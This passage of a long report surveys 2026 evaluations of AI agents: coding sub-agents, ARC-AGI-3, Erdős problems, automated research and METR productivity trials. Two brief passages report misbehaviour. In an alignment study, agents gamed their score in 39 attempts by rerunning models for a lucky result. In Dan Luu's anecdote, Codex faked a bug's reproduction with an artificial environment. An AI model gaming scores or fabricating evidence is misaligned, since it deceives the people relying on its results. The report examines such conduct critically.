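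According to Anthropic's published feature list, quoted in CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео*, the operating system starts on a laptop and has its own kernel and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. It also stores files permanently and has windows, a login screen, an installer and built-in Claude features.

If the account is complete, this was a harder planning problem than the Fermat repeat. The agents had to decide what the system should contain and how its parts should communicate, without 59 milestones to guide them. They also had no equivalent of Lean. An operating system can start correctly and still lose files after a power cut, and no single program can check for every such fault.

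Outsiders could check very little of this beyond watching Anthropic's video, which shows the system running. CNews reported that, as of 10 November, Anthropic had released neither the source code nor an installable copy. It had not said which laptop it used or how much memory the system needs. Nobody outside the company could tell what language the agents had used, whether the code was secure or how well they had divided it into parts.

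Readers could test Cursor's claims about its browser because the code was public. Nobody could do that with the operating system, so the lack of similar complaints is not evidence of its quality or of how closely the agents followed existing systems such as Linux.

AI had helped to produce a working operating system before. According to CNews, a GitHub user called Viralcode used AI in March 2026 to generate Vib-OS, which has windows, looks much like macOS and can run some games. Anthropic's project differs mainly in that one model reportedly organised a thousand agents without human help, which cannot be confirmed from a video of the finished system.

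### When sub-agents help with ordinary coding

The Fermat runs and the operating system do not show how well one agent would have done on the same task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on 354 coding tasks in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. They ran each of three agents twice on every task, once with the option to create sub-agents and decide what to give them, and once without that option. The model, prompt and time limit were the same in both runs.

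The table shows the share of tasks solved on two of the five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tasks are short repairs, while LoopsBench tasks each require a long series of changes to a project, with some parts depending on others.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified: alone | SWE-bench Verified: with sub-agents | LoopsBench: alone | LoopsBench: with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
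| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83.0% | 59.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 59.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Sub-agents helped most on the longest tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. The LoopsBench sample has only 28 tasks, so Claude Code's gain of 14.3 points amounts to four tasks. The average share of tests passed gives some support. Across the four benchmarks of longer tasks, the effect of sub-agents on this share rose with program size, from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 4.3.

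The losses are better established than the gains. Across all the tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code solved significantly fewer with sub-agents, while Codex's small gain could easily be chance. Claude Code's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 24 points, which suggests that it often divided work that one agent should have done alone. The modes that switch on sub-agents may have led it to do this.

Sub-agents also raised token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times that of working alone, depending on the agent. For each task it solved, Codex used 24.1 million tokens with sub-agents and 7.7 million without. Sub-agents rarely saved time, either. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Even among tasks that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster only 28% of the time.

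One ProgramBench task shows how a sensible division of work can still fail. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent first wrote the code that all the commands would share. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, which could work independently. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours.

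Two of the 20 sub-agents reported back before the deadline cut off the rest. The main agent had identified parts that could proceed separately, but it had not left time to combine them, and it never tested the results. The final program lacked some commands and passed 92 of its 440 tests.

Li and colleagues found coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents. The most common, with 154 cases, was using up the budget by creating too many sub-agents. In 128 cases, sub-agents stopped too early, and in 120, one agent overwrote another's finished work. Only 16 cases involved a part of the job that no agent had been assigned. Agents in these runs usually allocated the work successfully but had much more trouble with timing and combining the results.

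The time limits probably exaggerate some of these problems. On ProgramBench, Claude Opus 5 passed less than 2% of the tests with or without sub-agents, in runs that averaged about 39 minutes. The older Opus 4.7 had passed about half under the benchmark's much longer limit, so Opus 5's low score is mostly due to running out of time.

Each agent also attempted each task only once in each mode. Codex solved nine SWE-bench tasks only with sub-agents and nine others only without them. Li and colleagues take such cases as a sign that sub-agents can extend what an agent can do. But an agent run twice in the same mode would also solve slightly different tasks, so repeated runs are needed to separate the effect of sub-agents from chance.

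They found that sub-agents helped when they did complementary parts of the work, explored different solutions or independently checked the main agent's code. The work in the Fermat repeat was unusually easy to divide into complementary parts. Once the agents had settled on the statements to prove, sub-agents could prove them in parallel, and Lean could check each proof as it arrived. By contrast, parts of an ordinary program often share files and data, so a change that works for one sub-agent can break another's code.

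## Unfamiliar games, open mathematical problems and new research questions

Most of the tasks described so far had a published answer, such as a merged fix, a program's source code or a known proof. Recall is a weaker explanation for an agent's success when it plays an unreleased game, settles an open mathematical problem, or investigates a question whose answer is in an unpublished paper. Researchers ran all three kinds of test in 2026, with very different results.

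### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 from 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine what the player has learned. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of language and culture is little help. The designers also tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games.

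The foundation published 25 games as examples and kept 110 private, 55 of which it uses to test commercial models. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical person may well get stuck.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people:

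level score = (actions a typical successful person needs ÷ actions the agent needs)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. An agent that takes fewer actions than the person can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking for longer does not lower the score.

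Later levels count more towards the score. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. An agent that completes the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as a person on those three levels, it scores only 10%.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, frontier models could barely play its games. The best score at launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on 3 September.

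The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model sees its earlier moves and the notes it wrote with them, but not the private reasoning behind them. For example, it might work out that a red block opens a gate, but write down only the key it pressed. On the next move, it would have to work out the block's purpose again.

The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. It also condenses the history when it grows too long, as Codex does.

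In July, OpenAI had tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The official harness had also been dropping the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an even larger effect.

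| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither harness includes instructions for playing the games, so the model must work out the rules itself. Astra apparently had that ability in both harnesses but could not use it consistently when it kept losing its earlier conclusions. By contrast, harnesses that researchers had tuned to particular games before the launch supplied much of the skill themselves, so one of them raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

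The bottom rows of the table are harder to explain. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not say whether this happened.

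The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

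Astra could not have memorised the private games, but it may have been familiar with this type of game. The public examples had been available for more than five months, and OpenAI had studied them closely. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used their standard colour code in its reasoning without being given it. To limit this problem, the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and gave them different rules.

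Astra achieved these scores without running code, since the harnesses gave it nowhere to do so. It did write its notes in a shorthand that resembles code, such as "retract10 to 2" for one step of a plan. In another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run programs, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened.

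*Schema* (2026) has agents learn an unfamiliar game mainly by writing code that models it. ARC Prize gives no score for Astra's PRO-LONG runs, so they don't show how much the code helped.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open, and Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. He required that each be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

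In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom turn the list into a benchmark. An agent gets one attempt at each problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, and a separate program checks the proof. The agent has no internet access, but it can run Python and algebra software and search 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023.

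A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem in the same run, but that solution cost $405, which was over the limit. The harness didn't stop the attempt because it was calculating the cost at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which are about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the solution after correcting the prices.

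They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Over all the attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | How many colours certain infinite networks need | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
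| 126 | The primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Which tree-shaped patterns a network must contain | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times the cost of the benchmark run. None of the 172 attempts on the other 63 problems succeeded, and most of those problems had two to five attempts each. Astra could therefore solve a few problems repeatedly, but extra attempts did not help with most of the list. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

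In this test, the final answer is a program written in Lean. The agent can run the Lean checker on its work, as it would run tests when fixing a bug, but writing in Lean also makes the task harder. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a major result that the proof relied on. An agent could therefore find a correct argument but score nothing because it ran out of money while formalising it.

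A mathematician still has to check the formal statement of a valid Lean proof and judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of other proofs by Astra. Bloom did most of this work before the agents started, by choosing the problems and reviewing the statements that AI had formalised. His fixed list also avoided confusion like that of October 2025, when an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems.

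By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems on the list, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions regardless of their cost or the number of attempts, so it is not a benchmark score.

### A proof that counts the same thing twice

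Astra's solution to problem 548 is the easiest of the five to follow. The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n* ÷ 2 lines must contain every tree with *k* points.

For example, for nine points and trees of four points, the formula gives nine lines. Three separate triangles have nine lines in total and contain no tree of four points. According to the conjecture, every graph with nine points and ten lines contains every tree of four points.

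The proof starts by listing the points of the graph in every possible order. In each list, it counts the points that are joined to the first one by a line. If the graph has *n* points and *m* lines, these counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. A triangle has six possible orders, and the first point is always joined to the other two, so the total is 12.

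Next, the proof finds an upper limit for the same total. It builds up the tree step by step and shows that, if the graph does not contain the tree, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Putting the two results together gives:

2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n* ÷ 2. A graph without the tree therefore can't have more lines than the conjecture allows, which proves the conjecture.

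Counting the same thing in two ways and building up an argument step by step are both standard methods. The new part seems to be the choice of what to count. Mathematicians had proved many special cases since 1962 without finding this short general argument, so combining familiar methods in a new way was a real advance. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and say they had not yet fully digested the five solutions.

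Astra's four successful attempts at Problem 126 contained what Adamczewski and Bloom considered three distinct proofs, which reached results of different strength. This is further evidence that Astra was not simply recalling one hidden answer. Problem 571 is harder to judge. Bloom thinks its proof is the most difficult of the five, but it is still unclear how much the proof draws on earlier work.

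### Research questions from unpublished papers

In mathematics, Bloom supplied the questions and Lean checked the answers, but much research in other fields has neither a precise statement to prove nor a program that can test for success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public.

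One question was about the personalities a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data has changed so much that a model for analysing tables may no longer be reliable. The agents could search the web, but the original papers were not online. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

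The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days each, $3,000 for model use and additional money for processors. The authors gave the paper on personalities 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on tables 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

Engineering problems did not hold the agents back. Without help, they surveyed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, one agent found the fault and fixed it. The only technical fault that people had to repair was a bug in the harness. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

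The agents had more trouble deciding what evidence would answer the question. They began with ideas the authors found reasonable, but rejected most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on personalities, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It saw some promising results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

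The other agent tried a few ways to detect changes in data, failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model could reveal them. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failures don't show that every method will fail. The agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to them, although it had days left.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made their conclusions more honest, but they rarely looked for a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

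### What two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on a larger set of papers. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators to estimate the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and the median estimate was 30%. If that were the true rate, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time.

The run records are more informative than the two verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and saw many of the same problems, including experiments too small to support a conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided one earlier weakness by finding a real set of changing data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for the final paper.

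The reviews could be biased, since the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The authors had also worked on the questions for months, while the agents had six days, so the test doesn't compare them under the same conditions. The instructions required a paper, which may have pushed the agents to publish a negative result when they had little to report.

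Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have led them to notice failures more readily than signs of progress. They could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Their results are good evidence about what went wrong in these runs, but weak evidence about newer models or research in general.

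### Ten alignment failures and a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner got a much better result with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship programme. They gave agents ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

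Five agents worked on each behaviour at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a program to train the small model, and ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score and the code. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The work therefore depended heavily on writing code, and the agents got clear feedback soon after each run.

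On each test, the score measures how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the agent closed half of the gap to 100%. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean is zero if any result is zero, an agent could not succeed by improving the result on one test and ignoring another.

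The agents reduced all ten behaviours. In each case, their highest-scoring method also improved on the original model in a held-out test. Selected methods also worked when Chen and colleagues tried them on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The methods were rarely very original. Nearly all the attempts to reduce sycophancy used the same known approach of training the model on its own better answers. The agents made progress by trying many versions of such methods and keeping the ones that scored well.

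Anthropic's summary says that the agents achieved this "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The samples were small, so a method could lose about 10 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

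The score also gave the agents a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reports as its best came from a run with detected cheating.

### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not direct

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

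The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not improve it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods for each behaviour. A human idea scored zero if it reduced the unwanted behaviour but damaged the model's other abilities too much. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea passed this ability check with a score above zero.

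Choosing the best of many results also exaggerates how good it is. If 150 methods are equally good but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring one will appear about eight points better than it is. That is far too little to explain the 65-point difference on deception, but it could matter where the results were closer.

A direct comparison would give people the same processors as agents, the same access to scores and the same time to revise their methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not do this. It still shows that agents have a practical advantage, because an agent costs about $4 an hour and can try far more methods than a person. An organisation that wants a safer model can benefit from that even if people would do better with the same number of attempts.

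### When success has no automatic check

The agents in both research studies ran Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why Kirgis's agents failed and Chen's succeeded. The clearest difference is who defined success. Chen and colleagues chose the behaviours and the tests before their agents began. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves which data, experiments and results would make a convincing answer, and the human reviewers criticised those decisions most.

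The AI reviews were a poor substitute for a score. The reviewers told the agents that the papers were weak, but they mixed serious faults with minor ones and did not identify which new experiment would help. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

ARC-AGI-3 lies between these cases. The player starts without knowing the goal, but each game has a fixed one and moves to the next level when the player reaches it. Working out a hidden goal is difficult, but the result is easier to check than a decision about which goal is worth pursuing.

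A problem can be hard to solve even when a solution can be checked automatically. Astra failed to solve most of the 68 Erdős statements, although Lean could check a proof of any of them. Automatic checking makes it possible to recognise the rare attempt that works. This is especially useful for agents, because they can easily make many attempts and discard the failures.

The two studies also differed in other ways, including experiment size and number of attempts, so they don't prove that the missing check caused the failures. A better test would give two groups of agents the question about changing data. One group would receive a varied set of real data and a score for detecting the changes, and the other would have to choose its own data and score. If only the first group succeeded, the difficulty would probably lie in deciding what to measure.

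Chen and colleagues expect the same limit in their own field. A new kind of unwanted behaviour may have no test yet, or may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Someone would first have to notice the behaviour and work out how to measure it, and the team's agents have not shown they can do either.

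## How selection shapes what the public concludes

Discarding an agent's failed attempts helps people who want a solution, but it misleads anyone who hears only about the attempt that worked. Hearing mainly about an agent's worst mistakes misleads people in the opposite direction.

### What one success or one failure can prove

Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, and 40 groups each try it once, independently of one another. The chance that at least one group succeeds is:

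1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If the agent's true success rate were 50%, at least one success would be almost certain. News of a success is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely (100 ÷ 87) with the much better agent. A reader who had thought the two rates equally plausible should now think the higher one has about a 53% chance of being correct.

A success would be much stronger evidence if it came from a group the reader had picked in advance. That success is ten times as likely at a rate of 50% as at 5%, so the reader's probability that the rate is 50% should rise to 91%. A full count would be even stronger evidence, since exactly two successes in 40 would happen about 28% of the time at a rate of 5% and practically never at 50%.

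The same calculation applies to failures. If an agent does a job correctly 95% of the time and 40 people each give it one job, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them has an embarrassing failure to share. An agent that failed half the time would almost certainly produce one, so a failure story is again only 1.15 times as likely with the far worse agent. Popular agents have many more than 40 users, so there will always be stories of both success and failure.

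A single success is evidence against a success rate near zero. If an agent succeeded on average once in 1,000 attempts and 40 groups each tried once, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them would see a success.

### Choices that favour agents

People who test agents tend to choose tasks that come with a way to check the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment in which developers wrote a basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. AI gave them a 56% speed-up. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is unlike this, and that the models had probably trained on a lot of similar code.

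People also rarely report failed attempts. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this one of the biggest biases in judging AI tools, because someone whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to say so. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, including failures. It showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. At those rates, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% to 87% chance of producing at least one success.

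A large budget pays for more attempts, and reporting the cost per problem can make the total look small. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A reader could mistake that figure for the cost of each solution. If the team spent $300 on each problem it tried, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. GPT-6 Astra's results on Epoch AI's list also depended on spending. It solved two problems within the fixed budget and five over all attempts.

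Finally, companies often announce a result before outsiders can inspect it. Cursor's claims about FastRender had been public for two days when a critic reported that the published code did not compile. OpenAI staff had made a similar mistake about mathematics three months earlier.

### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature when he gave it a problem from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. It found a paper with the solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the two used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

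*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 received a link to or a screenshot of the page for every problem listed as open, with instructions to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite that listing. The task was to find existing proofs rather than write new ones.

This was still useful work. A mathematician looking for an old result usually has to follow long chains of references or guess which words its author used, and the result may belong to another field. GPT-5 could instead start from the problem itself. It could not find older papers by searching for the problem's number, because Bloom's numbering dates from 2024.

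Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. "Found" can mean "looked up" or "worked out", but "previously unsolved" meant that GPT-5 had worked the solutions out. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

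Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". His website lists a problem as "open" if he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already solved these problems. Weil deleted his post.

The search itself selected these ten problems, because GPT-5 looked for published solutions to every problem on the open list and could find a complete one only where the "open" label was wrong. The result showed that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, but gave no evidence that it could solve an open problem.

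### What happened after the correction

It would have been just as wrong to conclude that AI could not solve such problems. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began giving batches of them to GPT-5.2 that December. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced a solution to Erdős problem 333, which they believed was the first that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977.

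By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. The lesson many people could have drawn from October was therefore out of date in less than three months. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous 1946 conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI published that result with a paper in which nine mathematicians discussed the proof.

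Counts of AI's successes can still mix different kinds of work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examines a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which includes literature searches on 77 problems and formalisations of results for 184. It also describes how a team led by Google DeepMind screened 700 problems labelled open and found solutions to 13. It counts five of these as apparently new and eight as already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. Either way, 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because most of the 13 solutions were old and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

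Tao, quoted in The Decoder, says the problems also vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many of the easier ones have had little serious study, which can leave them open for decades.

### Choices that count against agents

Benchmark makers have a reason to drop tasks that current models already solve, because those tasks cannot show whether the next model is better. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the makers keep only the 100 or so that it fails on its first attempt. Its launch score is zero, but on a second attempt it would score about 50% without having improved. Choosing tasks this way makes the agent look worse at launch and later progress look faster.

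Choosing hard tasks by hand also lowers scores. Within the budget, Astra solved 2.9% of the problems that Bloom had picked for Epoch AI. Google DeepMind's agent solved 2.5% of 353 problems, which the team had chosen because they were already written in formal logic. The percentages are close, but Bloom's problems were probably much harder.

Small budgets can hide an ability altogether, as the short time limit in the sub-agent study did for Claude Opus 5 on ProgramBench.

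Academic papers often test old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models in published evaluations with the best available, using Epoch AI's general index of capability. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, or about one generation of models. Among 1,044 papers that tested a model that can reason before answering, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether that feature was on. A growing share of papers also drew conclusions about a whole class of models. The study did not rerun any experiments, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

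Old scores can mislead readers too. ProgramBench's launch result, with no program fully resolved, was out of date within a week.

Vivid failures spread easily too. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and made a video that seemed to prove it. When Luu tested the change by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. He still went on to use agents heavily, which a reader who heard only this story might not expect.

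### METR's trial of experienced developers

In July 2026, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) told Chinese readers that AI makes developers 19% less efficient. The figure came from METR's trial of February to June 2025, and the models used in that trial were more than a year old when the article appeared.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new code. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

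METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The main measure was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a task that took an hour without it would take about 71 minutes. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would have reduced the one-hour task to 48 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

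Many earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more useful work done. METR's trial avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

But the trial covered a narrow setting. The developers already knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues wrote that the slowdown did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that future models would fail to help in the same setting. The more lasting finding is that experienced people can misjudge whether a tool saves them time.

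### Why the follow-up could not measure the speed-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explained why they did not trust its results. The table gives the estimates from both experiments. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

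| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial: 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. A bigger problem was that more developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier.

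Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand (METR, 2026).

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the first eight to a trial, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

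Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up and a poor guide to its size.

However, a lower bound on speed is not necessarily a lower bound on value. Some developers told METR that they chose different tasks when they had agents. If nobody would have spent 20 hours doing a job by hand, doing it in two with AI does not save 18 hours. Luu compares such claims to a driver saying that a car saves 6,000 hours a year because walking would have taken that long.

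METR released its data, so outsiders could examine the problem. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, compared with 6% overall. A further calculation, which adjusted for the missing tasks and developers, gave 20%, but its author deliberately chose values that favoured a high answer and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

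People soon misreported the second trial as well. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Others missed it at first. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* says the original slowdown was "all over the place", but its writer found the February update only months later.

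METR has since looked for other kinds of evidence. Zvi summarises its later investigation of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate is about how fast models improve, not how long a developer needs for a task. The public version of the investigation leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully check those conclusions.

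### Why users talk past each other

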